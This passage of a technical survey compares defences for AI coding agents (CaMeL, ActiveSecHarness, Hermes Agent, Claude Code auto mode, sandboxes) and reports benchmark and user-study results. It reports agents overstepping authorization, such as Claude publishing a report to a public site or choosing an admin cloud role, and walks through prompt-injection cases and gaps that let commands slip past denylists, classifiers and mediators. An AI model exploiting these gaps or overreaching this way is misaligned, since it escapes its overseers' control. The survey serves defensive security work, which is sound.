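AgentDojo is the usual benchmark for such systems. It has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel, and 35 goals that an attacker tries to achieve by planting text in what the agent reads. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing mediator, tested an adapted version of CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

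A competitor's adaptation may not show CaMeL at its best. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL needs unusually detailed tool descriptions, because the privileged model must write code to handle a tool's output before that output exists. After adding those descriptions, they compared five models with and without CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better models seem to be better at planning before they see tool output, but their loss is still large.

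To test security, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo, which splits each AgentDojo task between an orchestrator and several specialized agents. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases on average and in 36.1% for GPT-4.1. With CaMeL running inside each agent, the average fell to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers do not conclude that it is immune, because the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the target.

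The attacks that succeeded despite CaMeL all exploited the assumption that an agent can trust its instructions because they come from its user. A specialized agent's "user" is the orchestrator, which can paste untrusted text from a database or website into the instructions it writes. The specialized agent then treats that text as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, control-flow integrity fails in any such hierarchy of two or more agents that has a tool with untrusted output, even if every agent is secure on its own.

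The fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each delegated task into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so agents must pass values that depend on tool output as variables, which the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against multi-CaMeL. It lowered scores on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

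Nikolaou and colleagues object to CaMeL's timing. Its policies examine one call at the moment it happens, so they cannot express a requirement such as "every open incident ticket must eventually be closed". A plan may also run for a long time before its last step breaks a rule. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a finite set of states and checks it before any tool runs. One of its rules for a security team reads:

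Always(isolated(host) ⇒ IR_approval(host, isolation))

No plan may cut a computer off from the network without approval from the incident response team. If some path through the plan breaks this rule, the checker returns that path and the privileged model tries to repair the plan. The checker assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

A more basic limit, noted in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), is that CaMeL's two-model design offers no solution when the untrusted data itself specifies the required steps. Coding agents constantly face this problem. For example, an error message determines which file to open next, and a bug report from a stranger may list the steps needed to reproduce the bug. CaMeL's planner could write a loop that gets a patch from the quarantined model and reruns the test, but it could not let the bug report determine the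 actions without giving up the property that makes it secure.

### An architecture that narrows what the agent may do

Hegelich and colleagues took the opposite approach in ActiveSecHarness, which they designed for coding agents. After the model reads a stranger's bug report, it can continue planning but has fewer permissions. Their slogan is "intelligence may propose actions, but it must never define its own authority".

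The architecture has four rings. Ring 0 is the mediator, which checks every tool call before and after it runs. No agent can modify it. Ring 1 is the human operator, who receives a decoded version of a suspicious command before approving it. Ring 2 contains the agents that coordinate or review work, and they hold short-lived grants. Ring 3 contains the workers, which start without network access and can reach only the workspace.

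An agent's authority comes from a signed token that lists permitted tools, folders, programs and network addresses, along with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. An agent that delegates work can issue a further token, but only under the condition

Scope(child) ⊆ Scope(parent)

so the new token may permit less than the old one and never more. Starting a helper agent therefore cannot widen anyone's access.

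The mediator also gives each session and each file a label with two parts. One part records how far to trust the source and has four levels: trusted, sanitized, derived and untrusted. "Derived" applies, for example, to a summary of an outside bug report. The other part is either public or sensitive. When an agent combines information, the result takes the worse value in each part. The labels then limit what the agent may do, even where its token would allow more:

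| Session label | What the mediator allows or refuses |
|---|---|
| Untrusted, public | Allows local inspection only |
| Derived, public | Allows reading and editing the workspace, unpacking archives and running tests without a network; refuses other shell commands and network access |
| Any level of trust, sensitive | Refuses arbitrary shell commands and network access |

Trust and secrecy need separate labels because they are different problems. With a single "tainted" flag, an agent that had read a bug report could no longer edit the code to fix the bug. Sanitizing a piece of text, for instance by removing invisible characters, improves only its trust level, since this does not show whether the text contains a password. A sensitive label stays until the mediator redacts the secret or the operator explicitly releases it.

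The mediator checks each call in a fixed order. It verifies the token, confirms that the tool's code still matches the registered version, and applies the label rules. It then runs more specific checks on archives, credentials and network addresses. If every check passes, the call runs in a cleaned environment with limits on memory and processor time. The mediator then searches the output for secrets and writes an audit record.

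Pirch and colleagues found that most agents keep their audit logs in simple files, which a malicious skill or tool can overwrite. Hegelich and colleagues also worry that a hijacked agent could read a detailed log to learn where the secrets are and which rules it has to get around. They split each record into a signed header for routine monitoring and an encrypted part with the details, and they keep both keys outside the workspace.

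One concern with the design is that summarizing untrusted data changes its label to derived, even though a summary of hostile text can repeat the hostile part. The rules for derived data limit the damage by blocking network access, but they still allow the agent to edit code. Another concern is the size of Ring 0, which unpacks archives, looks up network addresses, recognizes file types and judges password strength. All of that code belongs to the trusted computing base, and Anderson asked for a monitor small enough to test completely.

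### Actions that never reach the mediator

A mediator can refuse only the requests that reach it. Pirch and colleagues observe that in many OpenClaw-style agents, the agent's core, tools, memory and file access share one trust domain inside the application. A plugin loaded into that process can open a file directly through the operating system without making a tool call, so a mediator that checks only tool calls can't stop it. If the mediator runs in the same process, the plugin may also be able to alter it.

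A mediating component cannot check tool calls that take another route. IronClaw's WebAssembly runtime, for example, does not cover tools behind a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. Other designers put their checks in MCP itself because they assumed agents would make almost all of their tool calls through it. Pirch and colleagues report that agents increasingly integrate tools directly, so those calls bypass the checks.

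An action can also pass through the mediator under a false name. NemoClaw restricts file paths and keeps credentials away from the agent, but Pirch and colleagues note that someone can still register arbitrary tools or redirect a trusted tool's name to a different program. The code comparison in ActiveSecHarness is meant to catch this by having the mediator recalculate a fingerprint of the tool's code at every call.

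Because of these gaps, a mediator usually needs to be combined with confinement of the agent. Anderson required a reference monitor to run every time, and a harness cannot ensure that while other routes to the network or the disk remain open. The operating system can close those routes. In OpenShell, the only way out of the sandbox leads to the supervisor, and NVIDIA says that the kernel-level controls stay in place when the agent runs generated code or starts child processes. A plugin inside the sandbox can open a connection without going through the agent's tool calls, but that connection still reaches the supervisor. NVIDIA says that in NemoClaw, which relies on such a sandbox, only requests approved by the policy reach MCP servers and package indexes.

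A restricted language can help force actions through the mediating component. In CaMeL's form of Python, a plan can act only by calling tools, and WebAssembly does something similar for IronClaw. But the restriction covers only code in that language. The tools that CaMeL's interpreter calls are ordinary programs, and if one of them were a shell, the policy would again have to check a command string.

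Closing the other routes has a drawback, because the check that an agent can't avoid has the least information about what the action means. OpenShell's supervisor receives the plugin's connection as a request for a certain address, not as an email with a recipient and an attachment. A designer who wants rules about recipients and documents therefore also needs a mediator at the level of tool calls, and must make sure that the sandbox gives the agent no other way to send mail.

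### The failing test with labelled data

In the failing-test example, suppose the file with the hidden instruction arrived in an outside contributor's patch, and a mediator following the rules of Hegelich and colleagues labelled it untrusted. The agent holds a token for the project folder and the test runner. It starts with the label (trusted, public) and runs the failing test.

When the agent opens the contributor's file, the session's label changes to (untrusted, public), and the agent can only inspect local files. After a step that summarizes the file, the label becomes (derived, public). The agent can then edit the project and rerun the tests without network access, which is all it needs for the repair.

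The model follows the hidden instruction anyway and issues a call to read the developer's credentials. The mediator blocks it because the token does not grant access to that folder. The next call, to the stranger's server, fails because a session with derived data has no network access. Both failed calls go into the audit log, which gives the developer a reason to look at the patch again.

If the developer had left a key in the project folder and the agent had read it, the session's label would become sensitive. If the agent then copied the key into a notes file, the file would inherit the label, and so would any other agent that read the file, including one that normally has network access. That second agent couldn't send the key either, unless the mediator had redacted it or the developer had released it.

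This depends on the file having the right label. If the developer had merged the contributor's patch months earlier and the mediator treated the whole repository as trusted, opening the file would change nothing. The token would still protect the credentials folder, but the agent would keep any network access the token allowed.

The test run is a different kind of weak point. If the test code tries to open a connection, the mediator receives only a request to run the tests, which it allows. Confinement stops the theft in this case, because the tests run in an environment without a network and the connection fails.

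## Checking each attack surface separately

Suppose the agent has repaired the failing test and pushes the change to GitHub. The push is routine if the repository is private to the developer's team, but it may publish the company's source code if the repository is public. A sandbox that allows connections to GitHub allows the push in either case. A check written for Git pushes can look up who can see the destination repository and compare the push with what the developer asked for. Claude Code now makes such a check, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

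Per-surface checks are most useful when the agent is allowed to use a tool and the harm comes from how it uses it. Anthropic gives two examples from its staff's sessions. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the other, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a cloud role with full administrative control. An automated reviewer stopped both actions by comparing each with the request.

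A check can also read content. Developers often write security rules in CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's project instruction file. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared those rules with the product's built-in controls. A rule such as "never commit secrets" concerns what a file contains, which no permission pattern inspects. An automated classifier estimated that the built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of the rules, and human annotators' labels suggested an even lower share. Enforcing the rest requires a check that can read and interpret text.

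These checks are ordinary code inside the harness, so they need no kernel feature, administrator rights or virtual machine. They also let the agent keep using its tools, the network and the developer's files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host breaks the isolation.

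### Hermes Agent's layers

Nous Research's documentation page *Security* lists eight layers of defence in Hermes Agent. One is the container isolation described earlier, and most of the others each guard a single attack surface. Hermes Agent also has a scanner for third-party skills.

| Surface | Kind of check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| People who message the agent | Allowlist of users; refuses everyone else | Everyone on the list has equal authority |
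| Shell commands | Denylist of patterns, then a decision by a model or the user | Scripts and programs whose text matches no pattern |
| File writes | Denylist of protected paths | The shell can still write to those paths |
| Credentials passed to tool servers | Allowlist of environment variables | The server can still read files on the host |
| Project instruction files | Pattern scanner | Hostile wording that matches no pattern |
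| Third-party skills | Pattern scanner, then the operator's own review | Code that the operator does not read |

On messaging platforms, a stranger who writes to the agent gets a pairing code that expires after an hour. The owner must approve the code from the command line. Tool servers receive only a short list of harmless variables, such as the user's name and language, plus whatever the operator has set for that server.

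Shell commands get the most elaborate treatment:

1. Hermes Agent refuses a few catastrophic commands, such as wiping the root of the file system, under every setting. It also refuses anything that matches the operator's own deny rules.
2. It compares the command with a list of dangerous patterns, including recursive deletion, changes to system settings and uploads of credential files. A command that matches nothing runs.
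3. If a pattern matches, a second language model assesses the risk. It approves harmless commands, refuses clearly dangerous ones and refers the rest to the user.
4. The user has five minutes to answer, and silence counts as refusal. Scheduled jobs, which have nobody to ask, refuse by default.

Operators can make Hermes Agent ask about every command that matches a dangerous pattern, or turn the prompts off. The patterns also catch invisible characters that make the command on the user's screen differ from the one that would run. When commands run in a container, Hermes Agent skips this check because the commands can't harm the host. But if the operator has passed a GitHub token into the container, a command there can still delete a remote branch.

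Several of these checks guard one tool while another tool can produce the same effect. The file tools block changes to SSH keys, but the shell runs under the same account and can overwrite them. The web tools block addresses on the private network, but a download command in the terminal isn't subject to that check. Nous Research documents both gaps and describes the file rules as a way to reduce accidents and give the model a clear signal to stop.

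In the failing-test example, the scanner misses the instruction because it covers instruction files such as AGENTS.md, and this instruction is in an ordinary file that the agent opens while debugging. The model reads the instruction and follows it, and with the default setup, the shell can read the developer's credentials. The attempt to upload them matches a pattern, so the second model or the developer can refuse it. If a program that the agent ran had uploaded them instead, the command's text might not have matched any pattern.

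### Claude Code's permission system

Every tool call in Claude Code enters one pipeline, so the permission system has the form of a central mediator. It belongs in this section because the checks inside the pipeline differ by surface, and some surfaces get almost none. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dive into Claude Code*, worked out the sequence from the source code of version 2.1.88:

1. If a rule denies a tool outright, the harness removes the tool from the list that the model receives, so the model does not waste calls on it.
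2. Any hooks that the user, an administrator or a plugin has added run next. They can refuse the call, require confirmation or change the arguments.
3. The harness applies the written rules. Deny rules override ask rules, and ask rules override allow rules.
4. If no rule settles the matter, the permission mode decides what happens. The standard interactive mode asks the user, while auto mode consults a classifier.
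5. If the operator has enabled the shell sandbox, an approved command still runs inside it.

The order in step 3 applies even when the allow rule is more specific. A rule that denies all shell commands overrides a rule that allows `npm test`. This makes exceptions awkward to write, but nobody can weaken a prohibition by adding a permission later. Approval from a hook cannot override a deny rule either.

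After a refusal, the session continues, and the harness returns the reason to the model, which usually looks for a safer way to proceed. A mistaken refusal therefore causes little disruption, but a determined or hijacked agent also gets another attempt. For this reason, Claude Code in auto mode stops and consults the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

### Approval fatigue

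Claude Code originally relied on the user's answer at step 4. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users read the prompts.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment that measured how often people refuse dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than developers would be at work, because the environment was artificial and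 nothing of their own was at stake.

People do push back when the question is worth their attention, and users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A permission prompt usually shows one raw command, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies as the least informative format for the reviewer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. The user had turned approvals off in 80 of these and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some overlap. One such prompt requests permission to run a project's setup script without showing the script's contents.

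Many users turn off permission prompts when the prompts interrupt them too often. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that rules written by users in advance blocked less overreach than either approval of each action or review by a model. Yan divided 113 people without a software background into three groups, one for each method, to supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The group with rules, which set each one to "allow", "ask" or "never", blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points less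 than the group that relied on the model. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133.

In that study, people who judged each action did slightly better than the model, whereas Anthropic's testers did far worse than its classifier. Yan's participants judged only 18 actions, so they had little time to tire, and the prompts described each action's consequences. Human review seems to work tolerably when people have few actions to judge and the prompts are easy to understand, but coding agents rarely meet either condition.

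### What auto mode checks

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier model's judgement. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's earlier account divides actions into three tiers. Tools that only read or search run without review, as do actions covered by a narrow allow rule. Edits inside the project folder also run without review, because the developer can inspect and reverse them with version control. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and file changes outside the project.

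The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security settings and bypassing review. They also specify that a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize a mass deletion.

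Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. It leaves out Claude's own messages so that the agent cannot argue for its action, and tool outputs because planted instructions usually enter there. A separate probe scans the tool outputs and adds a warning to Claude's context if it finds a likely injection.

In Anthropic's first published tests, the classifier stopped 83% of overeager actions, meaning actions in which Claude was trying to help but exceeded what the user had authorized. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. Applied to 1,000 benign commands and 100 overeager actions, those rates give:

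| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 benign commands | 4 | 996 |
| 100 overeager actions | 83 | 17 |

The first stage alone would have stopped about 93 of the overeager actions, but it would also have blocked 85 benign commands. The second stage releases 81 of those commands and lets roughly ten more overeager actions through.

Overeager actions are presumably much rarer in practice than in this example. If there were one for every 1,000 benign commands, the classifier would block nearly five benign commands for each overeager action it caught. That is tolerable because a mistaken block usually leads only to a retry. The 17% miss rate is based on just 52 recorded actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

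In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the deletion or the overwritten history as dangerous but mistook a loosely related remark from the user for permission. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

### Newer tests of the classifier

Anthropic ran the dangerous commands from the 1,053 sessions through auto mode, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Of the 116 it allowed, the human testers had refused only six, so a tired reviewer checking the commands the classifier allowed would have added little protection. The company also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, to build attacks on the classifier. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the repository and its surroundings, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

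In another commissioned test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode. Anthropic's latest models averaged a 0.09% attack success rate even without auto mode, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance to attack. Willison responded to the announcement by asking for "more independent confirmation".

Independent tests have produced much worse numbers. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code maintenance jobs in which permitted targets, such as the user's own files, sat next to forbidden ones, such as a colleague's. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorized actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorized ones. Part of the problem was the exemption for edits inside the project. According to BestHub, 93 of the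 253 actions were file edits that never reached the classifier. Anthropic had assumed that serious damage would come from shell commands, but an agent can often do the same damage by editing a file.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated these tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Their checkers approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions, and there was no statistically significant difference between how often they blocked forbidden actions and how often they blocked permitted ones. The checkers were also inconsistent. Over three rounds, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and then 16 of the same 24 actions.

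Yang and colleagues then looked for the cause. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. The user had asked for old files to be deleted and hadn't mentioned whose. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits and resubmitted the same actions, the checkers improved sharply:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
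|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, then 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Codex | 92%, then 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, then 20% | 29%, then 2% |

The agents improved as well. In 384 complete reruns with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

This explains much of the gap between the 17% and the 81%. Anthropic's sample consists of actions that an employee refused or that someone later flagged, so they were recognizably wrong in context. The benchmark's actions broke a rule that nobody had written down. A classifier can judge intent only as far as the user has expressed it, and users often leave out limits that seem obvious to them. The improved figures are a best case, because Yang and colleagues used the answer key to write complete and correct limits, and real users would forget some.

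Two weaknesses remained after the limits were stated. First, Codex's checker, which rates how risky an action is and how well the user authorized it, approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorized. Second, hiding tool outputs from a checker can remove information it needs. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier query. Yang and colleagues tested a range of models as checkers, using the same procedure for each, and found that they missed 60% of forbidden cancellations without those outputs and 4% with them. But showing the outputs to the classifier would reopen the channel that Anthropic closed to guard against prompt injection, and Yang and colleagues did not test outputs containing hostile text.

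### Why a denylist of commands cannot be complete

A pattern rule for shell commands matches a command's text, but many different texts can have the same effect. Nous Research raises this objection to its own approval gate: "Shell is Turing-complete; a denylist over shell strings is structurally incomplete." A shell command can carry out any computation, including one that assembles the forbidden command as it runs, so no denylist can cover every harmful text.

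Nous Research has nevertheless improved this method considerably. Before comparing a command with the operator's deny rules, Hermes Agent removes quotation marks used to disguise it, splits compound commands, and checks the commands passed to common programs whose job is to start other programs. The documentation lists what the matching does not resolve, including variables, aliases, renamed programs and the contents of scripts, so a denied command hidden in one of these ways can still get through.

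Thorough checking also takes time. Liu and colleagues cite security researchers who found that, for very long compound commands, Claude Code stopped applying deny rules to each part and showed the user one general prompt instead, because checking every part had frozen the interface. The protection had depended on commands being short enough to check.

Defenders of denylists reply that most dangerous commands are accidents. An agent that deletes the wrong folder has no reason to disguise the command, so it will probably use a standard form that the list contains. Nous Research accepts the list on these terms, and it welcomes reports of ways around the patterns as ordinary bugs but doesn't treat them as security vulnerabilities. This is a good answer for accidents, but it doesn't help against an attacker who can choose the command's wording.

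A designer can also require approval by default. Claude Code prompts the user about any command that no rule covers, so an unfamiliar spelling is not silently approved. The extra prompts tire users, who respond by adding broad allow rules. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, is close to permission to run anything. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is active, but Anthropic says its list of them "will inevitably be incomplete".

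Judging effects instead of text avoids much of the problem. Auto mode's classifier is instructed to do this, so if Claude writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. That works when the script's text is in the transcript. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a case where the code was not in the transcript. A user asked Claude Code to run a compiled deployment tool, which also overwrote a source file. Auto mode allowed it because the user had requested exactly that command. The alternative tested in the paper first runs the command in a sandbox and gives the approver a short report of what changed. The report showed that the source code had been replaced by a comment, and the approver blocked the command. Median approval time was 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. This check needs a sandbox, so it lacks one advantage of per-surface checks.

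### Settings that took effect before the trust prompt

Security checks cover only the places where designers thought to add them. When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code shows a prompt asking whether they trust the folder, and its permission system governs later tool calls. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in which code ran before the developer answered the prompt. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup. Those settings could define a hook, so whoever wrote the repository could run code on the developer's machine.

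The model had not yet requested anything, so there was nothing for the deny rules and approval prompts to examine. Liu and colleagues describe this as a timing problem. A diagram of the permission system shows the order in which checks apply to a tool call, but not when each check becomes active during start-up.

Public vulnerability records describe several flaws of this kind in Claude Code. Version 1.0.39 fixed the one in MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), which involved plugins for the package manager Yarn. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59041* (2025) describes how Claude Code, until version 1.0.105, used an email address from the project's Git settings in a start-up command. Version 1.0.105 still contained the flaw in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), which allowed project code to run before the user accepted the trust prompt. Version 1.0.111 fixed that flaw.

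Anthropic fixed the three cases it describes with a general rule rather than a check for each setting. Claude Code now waits until the user accepts the trust prompt before it reads or runs the project's own configuration. This rule also covers settings that nobody has listed, as long as all the start-up code follows it. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting local connections the same way as requests from the internet.

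Hermes Agent had a similar flaw a year later. It scanned a project's instruction files for hostile text, but Git also reads settings from the repository, and one can name a program to run. According to OSV's *Hermes Agent 0.18.2* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, Hermes Agent refreshed Git's status when a user opened a repository and sent any message, which ran the program with access to the user's API keys. Nous Research has fixed the flaw, which affected versions 0.18.2 to 0.21.0.

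Developers can repair flaws in per-surface checks quickly. Liu and colleagues report that Anthropic patched the four Claude Code vulnerabilities they examined within weeks of disclosure. Quick repair limits how long a known gap stays open, but it adds one more thing to maintain and cannot protect anyone before the first report. A sandbox policy can also have omissions, such as leaving the wrong folder readable. But a sandbox around the whole process would have applied its limits to the start-up code even though nobody had listed that code as a danger.

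## Combining the three and choosing which layer is the boundary

Few designers rely on a single strategy. Claude Code can apply written rules, hooks, a classifier and a sandbox to the same shell command, and NVIDIA's OpenShell combines a mediator with kernel restrictions. Security engineers call this defence in depth, where each layer is meant to catch what the others miss.

The layers can differ in strength, but the designer has to choose one as the security boundary, the layer that must hold when all the others have failed. The choice affects which bugs the developers treat as urgent and what an operator can safely connect to the agent. Hermes Agent is a useful example because its developers changed their choice of boundary within a few weeks.

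### Hermes Agent's change of policy

In a copy of the project's security policy from April 2026, Nous Research called command approval "a core security boundary". The policy counted prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it led to a concrete bypass of the approval system, tool restrictions or container sandbox. A way to get a destructive command past the approval prompt was therefore a vulnerability.

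Nous Research had rewritten the policy by 31 May. An analysis of Hermes Agent published that day (Open Agent AI Security, 2026) cites the new position that only the operating system is a boundary against a hostile model. The long release notes for version 0.15.0, dated 28 May, do not mention the change.

Under the new policy, the approval gate, secret redaction and the skill scanner are heuristics. Bypassing one is an ordinary bug, which people can report in public and for which Nous Research issues no advisory. Successful prompt injection alone doesn't count as a vulnerability either. A report now has to show a further failure, such as an escape from the declared isolation, an unauthorized person using the agent, or a credential leaking through a mechanism that should have stopped it.

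Rewriting the policy changed what an operator can rely on, but not how safe the software is. Both versions of the policy describe an agent that runs commands directly on the host by default. For an operator who kept that default, the April version declared the approval prompt a boundary. The same operator now has no boundary against a hijacked model, and Nous Research treats shell access to files elsewhere on the host as a consequence of the chosen setup.

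The new position is more accurate. The April policy offered a setting that automatically approved dangerous commands after a delay, which is hard to reconcile with calling approval a boundary. It also acknowledged that blocking a file tool does little if the shell can still access that file.

However, users who keep the default setup have only the heuristics, and without an advisory they may never learn that they should update. Attackers can also read public reports as soon as the maintainers can. This is a smaller problem because Nous Research's code is open and its list of dangerous patterns was never going to be complete.

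The user documentation only partly reflects the new policy. On its *Security* page, Nous Research still promises to cover "every security boundary — from command approval to container isolation". Nous Research's *Secure Hermes on a work machine* is closer to the policy. It lists the default setup as having no isolation and names the container as the boundary when commands run in Docker. Someone who read only the *Security* page could reasonably expect more protection from the approval prompt than its developers now promise.

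### How vulnerability databases treat the same bugs

Public databases still list ways around these heuristics as vulnerabilities. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2509* (2026) describes an injection flaw in Skills Guard, Hermes Agent's scanner for third-party skills. The flaw scores 7.3 out of 10 (high) on version 3 of the standard severity scale and 5.5 (medium) on version 4. Both scores are based on the attack needing no user action, which is odd because the scanner's verdict matters only when somebody installs a skill.

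According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-9353* (2026), an entry for the same flaw dated 26 May, Nous Research did not respond when contacted, but the fix shipped two days later. Corgea's *hermes-agent has an Injection issue* links the flaw to a code change that Nous Research's *Hermes Agent v0.15.0 (2026.5.28)* (2026) lists as routine hardening of the scanner's patterns. The release notes credit the change to the GitHub user whose write-up GitLab links to, so the person who publicized the flaw apparently also supplied the patch. Nous Research merged the improvement without treating it as a security incident, much as the new policy prescribes.

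CraftedSignal also lists a flaw in the approval gate, in the function that recognizes dangerous commands. It classes the flaw as operating-system command injection, but Nous Research now excludes reports of flaws like this one. Positive Technologies' *Nousresearch · Hermes-Agent · CVE-2026-9350* classes another flaw in the approval code as missing authorization. That flaw affected versions before 17 April, and the April policy counted a bypass of the approval system as a vulnerability. Its status under the new policy is less clear. If the agent's batch runner failed to apply the gate at all, rather than applying it and finding no pattern that matched the command, the flaw may still qualify, because Nous Research still accepts reports of code that contradicts an operator's reasonable expectations.

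A database entry records that a component failed at its job, while the policy covers failures of components that the project promised would hold. Vulnerability counts are therefore a poor way to compare agents, because a project that issues advisories for bypassed heuristics will have a longer list than one that doesn't, even if their code is identical. On 27 August 2026, OpenClaw counted 647 advisories in its own public repository and none in Hermes Agent's, although outside organizations had published vulnerability records for Hermes Agent. vuln.today's *Nousresearch* page lists 39 of those records. OpenClaw competes with Hermes Agent, but it warns readers not to treat the counts as a safety score.

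### Anthropic's environment-first rule

Anthropic similarly concluded from its own incidents that designers should first contain the agent at the environment and then steer the model's behaviour through training, system prompts and classifiers. In the phishing exercise described earlier, safeguards that compare an action with the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

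Anthropic's description of auto mode, Claude Code's classifier for approving actions, only partly fits this rule. In one passage, the company writes that the model layer must compensate when no environmental defence is available, and that auto mode exists to do this. In a footnote, it calls auto mode one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. The difference matters because auto mode is now the default on several plans, while the shell sandbox was optional in the version Liu and colleagues examined. If a developer leaves the sandbox off, a classifier is the last automatic check before a command runs with the developer's full authority.

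Anthropic also advises matching the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to judge the agent's actions. This is why Claude Code asks developers about exceptions, while Claude Cowork doesn't ask office workers. Anthropic regards a mismatch either way as a failure, because needless restrictions waste experts' time and weak isolation leaves other users with decisions they can't make safely.

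This advice is weak because skill doesn't guarantee attention. The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Liu and colleagues cite usage data showing that the rate of automatic approval rises from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be supervising the session as a whole rather than each step. Anthropic considers this broader supervision fallible too, because mistakes become harder to notice as agents write more ambitious commands and users run several agents at once.

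Nous Research instead matches isolation to the trustworthiness of what the agent reads, which it calls the most important decision in securing a deployment. This criterion can conflict with Anthropic's, as it does in the failing-test example. Anthropic's criterion permits a sandbox with exceptions that the developer approves, because the developer can judge shell commands. But the agent is reading a file from an outsider, and Nous Research supports only a sandbox around the whole agent when input comes from sources the operator doesn't control. The stricter answer seems right here, since the developer's skill helps only if they look closely at the harmful command.

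A boundary also has to be well built. In Anthropic's products, the virtual machine monitors, gVisor and seccomp held up, but a network proxy that the company wrote failed. Anthropic therefore recommends established components, which have survived years of attacks, over custom ones.

### Checking each action or controlling who gets in

Liu and colleagues compare Claude Code with OpenClaw and attribute much of the difference in their safety designs to how people deploy them. A developer starts Claude Code at a terminal, so there is little doubt about who is giving the instructions. The danger is in the agent's actions, and Claude Code evaluates each one. Among other coding agents, SWE-Agent and OpenHands rely mainly on containers, while Aider relies mainly on Git to undo changes. Git can restore a damaged file but can't undo the leak of a credential.

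OpenClaw runs behind a gateway, a program that receives messages from chat services and passes them to the agent. A stranger can try to send the agent orders at any time, so OpenClaw's main defence is controlling who has access. On channels that use pairing, OpenClaw challenges unknown senders, and a device needs approval before it gains broader access.

The default setup does much less to limit what happens after that, because sandboxing and command approval are both off. OpenClaw describes this setup as an assistant for a single trusted operator. It regards user roles within one gateway as an aid to collaboration and advises people who don't trust each other to run separate gateways.

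This design is coherent for someone whose agent takes orders only from them. But if the owner asks the agent to summarize an email, the email's text reaches the model even though its author never passed the access check. An agent that reads mail therefore needs limits on its actions as well as access control.

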